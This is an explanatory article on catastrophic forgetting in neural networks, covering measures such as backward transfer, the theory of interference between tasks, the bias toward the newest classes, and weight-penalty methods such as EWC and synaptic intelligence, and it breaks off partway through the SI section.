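# Catastrophic forgetting in continual learning, and how training on synthetic data changes it

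## What is catastrophic forgetting, and how is it measured?

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of performance on earlier tasks when a neural network trains on later ones. It is the central difficulty of continual learning, the practice of training one model on a sequence of tasks or datasets, usually without full access to the earlier ones. A pianist who takes up the violin can still play the piano, but neural networks mostly cannot retain old skills this way. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi report in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) that companies with new data to add tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together, at great expense.

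A neural network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, often millions or billions of them, and is usually trained by gradient descent. For each small batch of examples, the training procedure computes a loss (a number for how wrong the outputs are) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that would lower it. The loss covers only the examples in that batch. If pictures of cats and dogs are mixed with pictures of cows and horses, the weights settle where the network can handle all four animals. If all the cats and dogs come first, later steps reduce the loss only on cows and horses, and the network can lose its ability to recognize cats and dogs. A lack of capacity doesn't explain this forgetting, because the same network can learn all four animals from mixed data.

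### The early demonstrations

Researchers knew in the 1980s that training a network on new tasks would disturb what it had already learned, but they expected the damage to be mild. Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the effects of the many small weight changes on earlier tasks would mostly cancel out.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) demonstrated catastrophic forgetting with arithmetic. They trained a network on the 17 sums involving the number one (1 + 1 to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 to 1 + 9) until it got all of them right, and then trained it on the 17 sums involving two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that the network's score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the new ones, to 1% after five more, and to zero by 15 rounds.

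The word "catastrophic" came from a comparison with people. In 1959, Barnes and Underwood taught volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. They forgot the first pairs gradually. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a similar task, and it lost almost all of the old pairs after an amount of new training that left people with about half of them. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss in networks trained on items one after another. As training continued, the networks' ability to distinguish studied items from new ones also declined or fluctuated.

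These results were an extreme case of the "stability-plasticity dilemma", a term that Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces to his own work of 1980. Stability is how well a model keeps what it has learned, and plasticity is how well it can still learn something new. Too much plasticity means new learning keeps erasing the old, and too much stability prevents the model from learning anything new (Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin, 2013, *The stability-plasticity dilemma*). Forgetting is sometimes desirable, and Grossberg points out that adults should not keep the motor settings that suited their arms in infancy.

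### Three settings

How bad the forgetting looks depends heavily on what the network has to do when it is tested. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) separates three settings, which can all be illustrated with MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. A network trains on five tasks in order, each with two digits: first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9. It is then shown a picture of a 2.

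- In task-incremental learning, the network also receives the information that the picture comes from the second task. It only has to choose between 2 and 3.
- In domain-incremental learning, it does not know the task, but the possible answers are the same in every task. Here the question could be whether the digit is even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, it does not know the task and must pick the right digit out of all ten.

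van de Ven and colleagues ran ordinary sequential training, with no protection against forgetting, in each setting. Final accuracy was 84.3% in the task-incremental setting, 60.1% in the domain-incremental one and 19.9% in the class-incremental one. Training on all the digits at once gave between 98% and 99.7% in every case. The raw scores need some care, because guessing earns 50% in the first two settings and only 10% in the third. A network that was perfect on the latest pair and guessed on the other four would score 60% in the domain-incremental setting. One that was perfect on the latest pair and wrong about everything else would score 20% in the class-incremental setting. By that reckoning, sequential training kept next to nothing in either.

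The class-incremental setting is still the hardest, and forgetting is not the only reason. The network sees 0 with 1 and later 2 with 3, so it is never trained to tell a 1 from a 2. Perfectly preserving what it learned in the first stage would not teach it that distinction. van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is why methods that only preserve old behaviour do poorly here, while methods that bring back old examples do much better. The task-incremental setting is a weak test of forgetting because training a separate network for each task avoids forgetting completely. Most of the methods in their comparison scored below small separate networks of this kind.

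### Putting a number on it

The standard measures start from a table of accuracies. After each stage of training, the researcher tests the model on every task it has seen so far. A made-up example with three tasks, in per cent:

| | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 95 | 60 | 40 |
| Task 2 | – | 94 | 70 |
| Task 3 | – | – | 93 |

Write $a_{k,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after stage $k$, and $T$ for the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, defined the two most common summaries:

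$$\text{average final accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} a_{T,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j}-a_{j,j}\right)$$

Average final accuracy is the mean of the last column, (40 + 70 + 93) / 3 = 67.7. Backward transfer is the mean change in score on the earlier tasks, from just after the model learned each one to the end of training. Task 1 went from 95 to 40, a change of −55, and task 2 went from 94 to 70, a change of −24, so backward transfer is −39.5. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value, which is rare, means that later training helped with earlier tasks.

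Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, prefer to start from the best score the model ever had on a task before the final stage:

$$\text{forgetting measure} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{k<T} a_{k,j}-a_{T,j}\right)$$

In the table above, accuracy on both old tasks peaked right after the model trained on them, so the forgetting measure is 39.5, the same size as backward transfer with the sign reversed. The two measures differ in size when training on a later task improves accuracy on an earlier one before it falls. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, accuracy on the first of four tasks is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each successive task. The forgetting measure is 0.3, the fall from the peak of 0.8, while backward transfer is -0.2, the change from the initial 0.7.

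None of these numbers is enough on its own. Suppose a network learned task 1 in the table and then froze, guessing at tasks 2 and 3, each with two possible answers. Its final scores would be 95, 50 and 50, an average of 65, close to the 67.7 above. Its backward transfer would be zero because its scores would never change, even though it had learned only one task. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore add a measure of "intransigence", how far the model falls short on each new task compared with a network trained on all the data together.

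Training for longer can help a network learn each task better but forget far more of it afterward. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained one network on 20 tasks made of rotated digits. With one pass over each task's data, average final accuracy was 0.53 and backward transfer was −0.08. With five passes, the figures were 0.43 and −0.40. These results imply that accuracy just after learning each task averaged about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five.

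### Language models have no list of old tasks

All of this requires a known set of earlier tasks, each with its own test. A large language model has no such list, because it is first trained on a vast and varied body of text. A developer then applies supervised fine-tuning, which is further training to predict given target outputs, such as answers to legal questions. The model might lose any ability it had before fine-tuning.

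The usual substitute is to test the model on a broad benchmark before and after fine-tuning. The most common choice is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026) describes this comparison as a widely adopted protocol and uses all 14,042 MMLU questions to test a model fine-tuned on a Panasonic industrial dataset. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) compares a model before and after fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks, and defines forgetting as the original model's MMLU accuracy minus the final model's.

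A test of one ability can miss losses in others. *CapTrack* (2026) measured many capabilities after instruction fine-tuning in the legal domain. Measured knowledge fell by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mostly on mathematics and code. Both families had larger losses outside knowledge. Robustness across languages fell by up to 29.4% in Llama, and the share of users' requests that answers covered fell by 18.5% in Gemma.

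Tests can also overstate forgetting, because a model can lose marks by answering in a different form. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a 3-point drop on commonsense questions in all 12 of its fine-tuned variants, which looked like forgetting. With a constrained answer format, the models instead gained 1.7 points on the same questions. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found a similar problem in models further pre-trained on a narrow domain. Under chat-style prompts, these models often replied in computer code that contained the answer, so they seemed to have forgotten a great deal. Much of the loss disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples.

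Format is one of several reasons a model can score badly on facts it still retains. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) invented biographies for 200,000 people. They trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 of them, then on questions about those people, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on half of the original questions and tested it on the other half, whose answers the retraining never supplied. It scored close to 100% when retrained from a point early in the last stage, and 96% when retrained from the end. The model had therefore retained the facts even though it had stopped producing them.

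In experiments with similar biographies, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, saw recall of some old facts collapse and then partly return while training continued on new facts alone. A slower, lasting decline followed. They conclude that one cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge by measuring accuracy at a single point in training. Psychologists had long tested for this difference by measuring how much faster a learner picks up old material the second time, and Hetherington and Seidenberg applied the test to neural networks soon after the first demonstrations of catastrophic forgetting. Networks that seemed to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, though French adds that later work found less shallow forgetting. Even when a fact is only hidden, someone using the model cannot retrieve it until the model is retrained.

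### Some tools

Accuracy registers a change only when the model's answer flips. KL divergence registers smaller shifts, by comparing two probability distributions over the same outcomes. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose a frozen copy of the old model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, while the new model gives each 0.5. The divergence from old to new is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. From new to old, it is about 0.51. Because the two values differ, the choice of direction changes what a training method penalises. The divergence is zero in both directions when the distributions are identical.

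Distillation means training one model to reproduce another model's output probabilities or generated outputs. Probabilities carry more information than a single label. For example, "0.9 cat, 0.1 dog" also indicates that the picture looks slightly like a dog. In continual learning, the model being copied is often the same network as it was before training on the new task.

Replay mixes examples of earlier tasks into the training on a new one, usually by adding the loss on the old examples to the loss on the new. This imitates training on all the tasks mixed together, where networks do not forget. Storing all the old data would make this easy, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* that it requires more storage and computing, and sometimes compromises privacy.

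LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by leaving the original weights fixed and training small low-rank additions to them. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA might train two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, with about 65,500 numbers in total, and add their product to the original. Removing the addition restores the old model exactly, but while it is in place, the model uses the combined weights and can perform worse on old tasks.

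### Two roles for synthetic data

Synthetic data are training examples that a model produced. They enter continual learning in two ways, and results about one are weak evidence about the other.

One use of synthetic data is to replace old data that are no longer available. A hospital that must delete its patients' scans could first train a generator on them, then mix generated scans into the training data when its classifier learns a new disease. This method, called generative replay, succeeds if the generated scans preserve what the classifier learned from the real ones.

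In the second role, the synthetic data are the new data and can cause the forgetting. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that the model Qwen-2-7B solved 46.2% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, before fine-tuning on a generated dataset and 39.7% afterwards. The paper attributes the drop to forgetting. That may be right, but the fine-tuned model also gave more constrained answers and drew less on background knowledge, so some of the missing ability may be hidden in the sense described above.

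Synthetic data can play two easily confused roles in the remedies that *Learn More, Forget Less* (2025) reviews: it can replace old data or serve as the new data. One remedy adds general data to the specialised data, and if a model writes that general data, it is a substitute for old data. In another, the model being trained writes the examples for the new task, so that they stay close to what it already produces and cause less forgetting.

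The examples can come from three places. The model being trained can generate them itself, which is easy for a language model. Another generator can supply them, such as a stronger language model or an image generator trained alongside a classifier. Or a researcher can make them by optimising inputs. The researcher freezes the old network, starts from an image of random noise, and uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels until the network confidently classifies the image as a cat, though it may not look like one to a person. A cruder, related method, which Robins called "pseudorehearsal" in 1995, feeds the old network random patterns, records its answers, and trains on those pairs along with the new task. Van de Ven and colleagues note that it worked reasonably well on simple problems, but that harder ones need inputs that resemble the real old data.

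## Why does learning a new task damage an old one?

A neural network uses largely the same weights for every task. The loss on a new task contains no term for the old one, so training can change weights that the old outputs depended on. Researchers call this interference. Another setting of the weights would often suit both tasks, but training cannot find it from the new examples alone.

### An example with two weights

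Interference occurs even in a model with two inputs, two weights and one output, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$. In the old task, the input (1, 0) should give 1. In the new task, the input (1, 1) should give 0. The weights (1, 0) fit the old task perfectly, but they give 1 on the new input.

If the loss is half the squared error, each step of gradient descent on the new example changes the weights by

$$\Delta w=-\eta\,(\text{output}-\text{target})\,x$$

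where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The new input is (1, 1), so both weights fall by the same amount every time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes them to (0.9, −0.1). The new output improves from 1 to 0.8, and the old output slips from 1 to 0.9. Training ends at (0.5, −0.5), where the new output is 0 and the old output has fallen to 0.5.

The weights (1, −1) fit both tasks, but reaching them would require lowering only the second weight, and training on the new example lowers both equally. Among all the weights that fit the new example, gradient descent in a linear model ends at the ones nearest its starting point. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) builds its theory on this property. Here training ends at (0.5, −0.5), which is about 0.71 from the start, while (1, −1) is 1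 away.

The gradients of the two losses show the same conflict. For a small step on the new task,

$$\text{change in old loss}\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

Training on the new task helps the old one if their gradients point in broadly the same direction, and harms it if they point in opposing directions. At the start of the example, the old loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so the first step raises the loss only from 0 to 0.005. After that step, the old gradient is (−0.1, 0) and the new one is (0.8, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.08, which is negative, so further steps on the new example keep raising the old loss. Replaying the old example would add its gradient to the update, and training on both examples would end at (1, −1).

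### Why partly similar tasks can interfere most

The damage to the old output depends on the angle between the two inputs. If the new input were (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, training would change only the second weight and the old output would stay at 1. If the new input pointed in the same direction as the old one, and one set of weights fitted both, the model's output on the new input would already be correct and training would not change the weights.

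For the angles in between, let $a$ and $b$ be old and new inputs of length 1, with an angle $\varphi$ between them, and let $w^*$ be the weights that fit both. After the old task the weights are off from $w^*$ by some error $e$. The old output is correct, so $e$ is at right angles to $a$. Suppose $e$ also has length 1. The model's error on the new input is then $\sin\varphi$, and gradient descent removes it by subtracting $(\sin\varphi)\,b$ from $e$. That subtraction changes the old output by $-\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which gives

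$$\text{old squared error}=\cos^2\varphi\,\sin^2\varphi$$

The sine measures how much correction the new input requires, and the cosine measures how much of that correction carries over to the old one. The correction is small at small angles. Near 90 degrees it is large, but little of it reaches the old output. The product is largest at 45 degrees, where it is 0.25, and is only about 0.03 at 10 or 80 degrees. The two-weight example is the worst case because its inputs are 45 degrees apart, and its old output ends up wrong by 0.5.

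Evron and colleagues prove the general version, for tasks with many examples that span many directions. Training on a second task is guaranteed not to damage the first, whatever the labels, only if every angle between the two tasks is exactly 0 or 90 degrees. If training alternates between the tasks, the most harmful angle shrinks from 45 degrees after one round to 30 after two and about 13 after ten, because alternating reduces the error very slowly when tasks are nearly parallel. The worst possible squared error, averaged over both tasks, also falls, from 0.125 after one round to about 0.009 after ten. Without repetition, a model can lose almost everything it learned earlier, and Evron and colleagues construct long task sequences where this happens even though consecutive tasks are similar.

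Deep networks also forget most when the old and new tasks are moderately similar. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, 2020) reports two results that seem to contradict each other. In one experiment, a network learned to tell deer from dogs, and then either cats from horses or planes from cars. It forgot less after learning the second pair of animals, the more similar task. In the other, a network learned to classify deer, dogs, ships and trucks, and then cats and horses. It forgot more about deer and dogs, which resemble the new classes, than about ships and trucks.

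Ramasesh and colleagues propose that similarity depends on what the network has learned to distinguish. A network trained only on deer and dogs has not learned to represent vehicles differently from animals, so it represents all the new tasks as fairly similar to the old one, and the less similar ones do more damage. A network trained on both animals and vehicles represents them so differently that learning about one barely disturbs the other. To test this, they trained a network with an extra "other" category, which encouraged it to represent unfamiliar images differently. They then made the second task by blending old training images with new ones in varying proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends.

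### Similar inputs with different rules

The 45-degree result assumes that one rule fits both tasks. Without that assumption, similar inputs can cause the most forgetting. If the old task requires the output 1 for the input (1, 0) and the new task requires 0 for the same input, no weights satisfy both, so learning the new answer means losing the old one. A single scale of "task similarity" therefore mixes up how alike the inputs are with how alike the input-output rules are.

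Theorists separate the two with teacher-student models, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the answers that a "teacher" network with fixed weights gives for each task. The researcher can then set exactly how alike the teachers are. Asanuma, Takagi and colleagues (2021) did this for a linear student in *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning*, separately varying the overlap between the inputs and the agreement between the teachers' weights. The student forgot least when the inputs overlapped little and the teachers' weights agreed. Its performance on the first task also often dropped sharply and then partly recovered as training on the second continued. Palit and colleagues later saw a similar pattern in language models, although the cause there may be different.

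Asanuma and colleagues find no peak in forgetting at intermediate input overlap when the two tasks have identical rules. Evron and colleagues point out that Asanuma's model forgets nothing in this case. This is because each input dimension is either shared by the two tasks or absent from one of them, so all the angles between the tasks are 0 or 90 degrees.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, studied a nonlinear student with one hidden layer and a separate output layer for each task. They distinguished the features a task needs from the "readout" that turns features into answers. Sorting digits as odd or even and sorting them as low or high could use the same features with different readouts. Counting blue squares and counting red circles need different features but could share a readout. In their equations, forgetting was again worst when feature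 similarity was intermediate. They suggested that the student can use separate hidden neurons for two unrelated teachers, but has trouble separating two that partly resemble each other.

Adding readout similarity complicated the results. In simulations, high readout similarity made the initial forgetting faster. For a given total of the two similarities, forgetting was worst when they were about equal. Tasks that were very similar but subtly different caused large errors that mostly disappeared with longer training.

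Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2025), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, offer the clearest formula. In a simplified version of their theory for wide networks with one shared output layer, the error on the first task after learning the second is

$$F=2\,(\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}-\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}})$$

The first quantity, $\gamma_{\mathrm{RF}}$, measures how much the two tasks rely on the same features, and $\gamma_{\mathrm{rule}}$ measures how similarly they use those features. The difference between the two quantities is small if the tasks share both features and rules, or neither. It is large if they rely on the same features but use them differently. On this scale, a network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so an $F$ close to 2 means the trained network does worse on the old task than one that always outputs zero.

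Shan and colleagues tested this with arbitrarily labelled photographs. They labelled photographs relevant to the task +1 or −1 and distractors 0. Learning the second task caused more forgetting of the first when the tasks shared relevant photographs with flipped labels, but not when they shared more distractors. The formula predicts forgetting poorly over longer sequences, because sequences with similar forgetting after two tasks could differ greatly after many.

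### Where in the network the damage lies

Forgetting does not affect all the layers of a deep network equally. Ramasesh and colleagues located the damage using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained three common designs of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on five classes, such as airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer, and then on the other five. Each task had its own output layer, and the tasks shared all the other layers.

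The researchers first compared each layer's responses before and after the second task, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The responses barely changed in the layers near the input but changed a great deal in those near the output. The researchers then reset some layers to their weights from before the second task. Resetting the layers nearest the output, apart from the output layer itself, restored much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the layers nearest the input restored far less. Finally, they froze the earliest layers throughout training on the second task and found that the network learned it about as well as it had without freezing, so the early layers from the first task were evidently good enough for both.

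Much of the information needed for the old task remained, even in the later layers. Ramasesh and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal responses to the old photographs of networks that had forgotten the first task, without changing the networks themselves. The table gives accuracy on the first task in per cent, where guessing would score 20.

| | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|
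| Before the second task | 86.9 | 77.1 | 79.7 |
| After the second task | 47.5 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| New linear classifier on the forgetful network | 80.2 | 75.9 | 79.0 |
| The same kind of classifier on an untrained network | 44.7 | 42.0 | 54.3 |

The last row is a control. A network has many more internal responses than a photograph has pixels, and a linear classifier might succeed just because it has more numbers to use, regardless of what the network had learned. The low scores on untrained networks rule this out.

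That classifier could draw on every layer. A stricter test retrains only the last layer, on the same features the original output layer used. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) applied this test to the same pair of tasks. After the second task, ResNet's accuracy on the first fell from about 85% to 63.6%. With a retrained last layer, it fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%, a much smaller loss than the similarity scores had suggested. On a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, and retraining the last layer raised it to 64.8%.

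A network can fail at an old task even when its features still contain the information the task needs, because the output layer relies on a particular arrangement of those features. Suppose training on a new task shuffled the features, so that the number that used to indicate fur now indicates wheels. The information would still be there, but the old output layer would give wrong answers. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call this "shallow" forgetting. They call it "deep" forgetting when the features no longer separate the old classes. In their experiments, networks pretrained on a large image collection showed almost no deep forgetting.

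These results probably overstate how much the network remembers, though. Features learned from the second set of photographs are also useful for the first, and a retrained classifier benefits from them as well as from any features the network has retained. Comparing the network with an untrained one doesn't rule out this effect. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that, without replay, the features of old classes soon behaved like those of classes the network had never seen, at least along the directions it used to separate its current classes. Retraining the last layer also requires labelled examples of the old task, which are often unavailable.

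### Why the newest classes win

Class-incremental learning adds another cause of forgetting because old and new classes compete in a single output layer. The layer gives each class a score, and the network converts the scores into probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to a class's score is the predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class, and the predicted probability for every other class.

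Suppose a network has learned to classify cats and dogs and is now training on cows and horses. Given a picture of a cow, it assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat", 0.1 to "dog" and 0.4 to "cow". The gradient pushes the score for "cow" up with a strength of 0.6, and pushes "cat" and "dog" down with strengths of 0.5 and 0.1. Every new picture is a cow or a horse, so training keeps pushing the scores for "cat" and "dog" down and never pushes them up. Because pictures of cats and cows share many features, the network also gives "cat" a lower score on pictures of cats.

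*Continual Learning in Deep Networks* (2021) breaks each score into parts to show how this happens:

$$\text{score}_i=\|z\|\,\|A_i\|\cos\theta_i+b_i$$

Here $z$ is the list of features for the picture, $A_i$ is the list of output weights for class $i$, $\theta_i$ is the angle between them, and $b_i$ is a constant added to that class's score. Only the angle reflects how well the picture matches the class. Training on new classes increases the length $\|A_i\|$ and the constant $b_i$ for those classes and reduces them for old ones, so a new class can get the highest score even when the picture matches an old class better.

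*Maintaining Discrimination and Fairness in Class Incremental Learning* (2019) measured these lengths while a network learned CIFAR-100 in five stages of 20 classes. The lengths were roughly equal after the first stage, but after every later stage the newest classes had much longer weight vectors than the older ones. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) used the same five stages and found that its baseline's predictions were strongly biased towards the latest 20 classes. The training data included stored examples of the old classes, but far fewer than of the new ones. Retraining only the last layer on all the data confirmed that this layer was heavily biased.

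The bias helps explain why van de Ven and colleagues' network kept little more than the latest pair of digits in the class-incremental setting. One simple remedy is to freeze the output weights of all classes missing from the current data, which removed much of the bias in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection* (2025). The opposite bias, towards old classes, can also occur but is less common, according to *SPARS* (2026).

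Some of the lost accuracy is easy to recover. *What Must Replay Preserve?* (2026) separates this part by adding the same number to the score of every class in the newest task, chosen so that the average predicted probability of those classes matches their true share of the images. Suppose "cow" and "horse" are the newest classes, and a picture of a cat scores 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 4 for "cow". Subtracting 2 from the scores for "cow" and "horse" corrects the answer. If "dog" had scored higher than "cat", the model would have lost some ability to tell the old classes apart, and no such adjustment would help because it cannot change their order.

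Replaying a few old examples does not fully repair the output layer either. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small store of old examples kept the old classes separable in the features, but the output layer needed far more examples. The gap between the two closed only when the network replayed nearly all the old data. With few stored examples, their features cluster tightly around the average for each class. Many boundaries then separate the stored examples perfectly, but most of those boundaries are in the wrong place for the full set of old pictures. The gap was much smaller when each task had its own output layer.

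### From linear models to deep networks

The exact results about angles and repeated tasks come from linear models. Asanuma and colleagues and *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning* (2024) also analyse linear models. The exact results extend to deep networks only in the neural tangent kernel regime, where a network is so wide that its features hardly change during training and it behaves like a linear model applied to fixed features. Ordinary networks change their features as they learn, so there is no reason to expect their worst case at exactly 45 degrees.

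Since the early layers barely change, Ramasesh and colleagues approximate the network by freezing all the features after the first task and letting only the output weights change. The change in the output on an old picture $x$ is then a sum over the new pictures $x'$ of the error on $x'$ multiplied by the overlap between its features and those of $x$. This is the two-weight example with learned features in place of raw inputs. If the features do not overlap, the old outputs stay the same however much the output weights change. But overlap doesn't guarantee forgetting, because a second task identical to the first would overlap completely and do no harm.

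Lee and colleagues allow the features to change, but their exact equations cover only networks with one hidden layer and a few hidden neurons, and their results on readouts come from simulations. Shan and colleagues study deep networks with one shared output layer and find that extra depth reduces interference, but their theory is exact only for infinitely wide networks. The simple formula above simplifies further by holding the hidden layers fixed at random values.

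*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) takes a more general approach, proving upper limits on forgetting instead of exact values. The limits hold for any convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys) when the model sees each example once. Small neural networks followed the same broad trends. But the limits never fall as the gap between the best weights for two tasks grows, so they cannot reproduce the peak in forgetting at intermediate similarity, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Linear theory, two-layer theory and experiments on deep networks all support that peak, although each measures similarity differently.

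Theories with fixed features also leave out how well a network has organised what it has learned. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate this with the function $y=|x|$, a symmetrical V. They built a network by hand in which a single weight controls the slope on both sides, then trained it only on positive inputs, repeatedly moving it towards a different slope and back. It kept the negative side far better than networks that had learned the same V by gradient descent, in which the two sides had no shared control. Small networks that draw images showed a similar advantage. However, even the hand-built network lost its symmetry if the new slope was too far from the old one.

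## How do penalties on weight changes protect old knowledge?

A weight penalty is an extra term in the loss that grows as the weights move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy of the network from before the new training. The plainest version, the L2 penalty, adds up the squared changes:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a weight, $\theta_i^*$ is its value in the reference model, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

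In the earlier two-weight example, training on the new input moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), although (1, −1) would have suited both tasks. An L2 penalty of strength 1 stops them at about (0.67, −0.33). The old output then falls to 0.67 instead of 0.5, but the new output is 0.33 when it should be 0. No strength leads to (1, −1), because the penalty resists movement in both weights equally. The second weight could have changed without affecting the old output, because the old input was (1, 0). Penalising only the first weight takes training to (1, −1).

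### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare the method to tying each weight to its old value with a spring, which is stiffer if the weight matters more to the old task. They derive the stiffness from Bayes' rule. For old data $A$ and new data $B$,

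$$\log p(\theta\mid A,B)=\log p(B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid A)+\text{constant}$$

The term $\log p(B\mid\theta)$ is the negative of the new task's loss. The term $\log p(\theta\mid A)$ is the log of the old posterior, the probability of each setting of the weights given the old data. This posterior serves as the prior for the new task. It contains everything the old data imply about the weights, so we could discard the old data if we knew the posterior exactly.

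For a deep network, the old posterior is too complicated to calculate. EWC approximates it near the old optimum $\theta^*$. The slope there is zero, so the leading term is quadratic:

$$-\log p(\theta\mid A)\approx\frac{1}{2}(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H\,(\theta-\theta^*)+\text{constant}$$

The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves in each direction. Using $H$ to make a quadratic approximation of the old loss amounts to replacing the posterior with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $\theta^*$.

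$H$ has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. EWC replaces $H$ with the Fisher information, which requires only first derivatives, and keeps only its diagonal, with one number per weight:

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim A}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

For each old input $x$, the answer $y$ comes from the model's own predicted probabilities. $F_i$ is large if a small change in weight $i$ would change those probabilities a lot. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, notes that this replacement assumes near-perfect predictions on the old task. The derivation also multiplies $F$ by the number of old examples, but EWC uses an adjustable strength $\lambda$ instead. The final loss is

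$$L_{\text{EWC}}(\theta)=L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

Suppose the old loss is half of $9\theta_1^2+0.25\theta_2^2$, so the old optimum is (0, 0) and the weights have importances of 9 and 0.25. The new loss is half the squared distance to (1, 1). With a penalty strength of 1, EWC gives $\theta_1=1/(1+9)=0.1$ and $\theta_2=1/(1+0.25)=0.8$.

| Training on the new task | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
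|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (1, 1) | 4.625 | 0 |
| L2 penalty | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.156 | 0.25 |
| EWC | (0.1, 0.8) | 0.125 | 0.425 |

EWC holds the important weight almost still and lets the other one move most of the way. Its new loss is higher than the L2 penalty's here, but its old loss is still much lower when the L2 penalty is strengthened to match its new loss. At a strength of about 1.87, the L2 penalty has the same new loss as EWC, 0.425, but its old loss is 0.56, more than four times EWC's. In this example, EWC's penalty exactly equals the old loss, so the result is the same as training on both tasks together. In a real network, the penalty only approximates the old loss.

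### Other ways to estimate importance

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli introduced synaptic intelligence (SI) in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (2017). EWC calculates importance after training on a task, while SI adds it up during training. At each step, SI multiplies the change in a weight by the slope of the loss in that weight, which gives the weight's approximate share of the change in loss. It adds up these shares and divides by the squared distance between the weight's starting and final values:

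$$\Omega_i=\frac{\sum_{\text{steps}}-g_i\,\Delta\theta_i}{(\text{total change in }\theta_i)^2+\xi}$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope, and the small constant $\xi$ prevents division by zero. If the sum is negative, the version in *Continual Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) sets it to zero.

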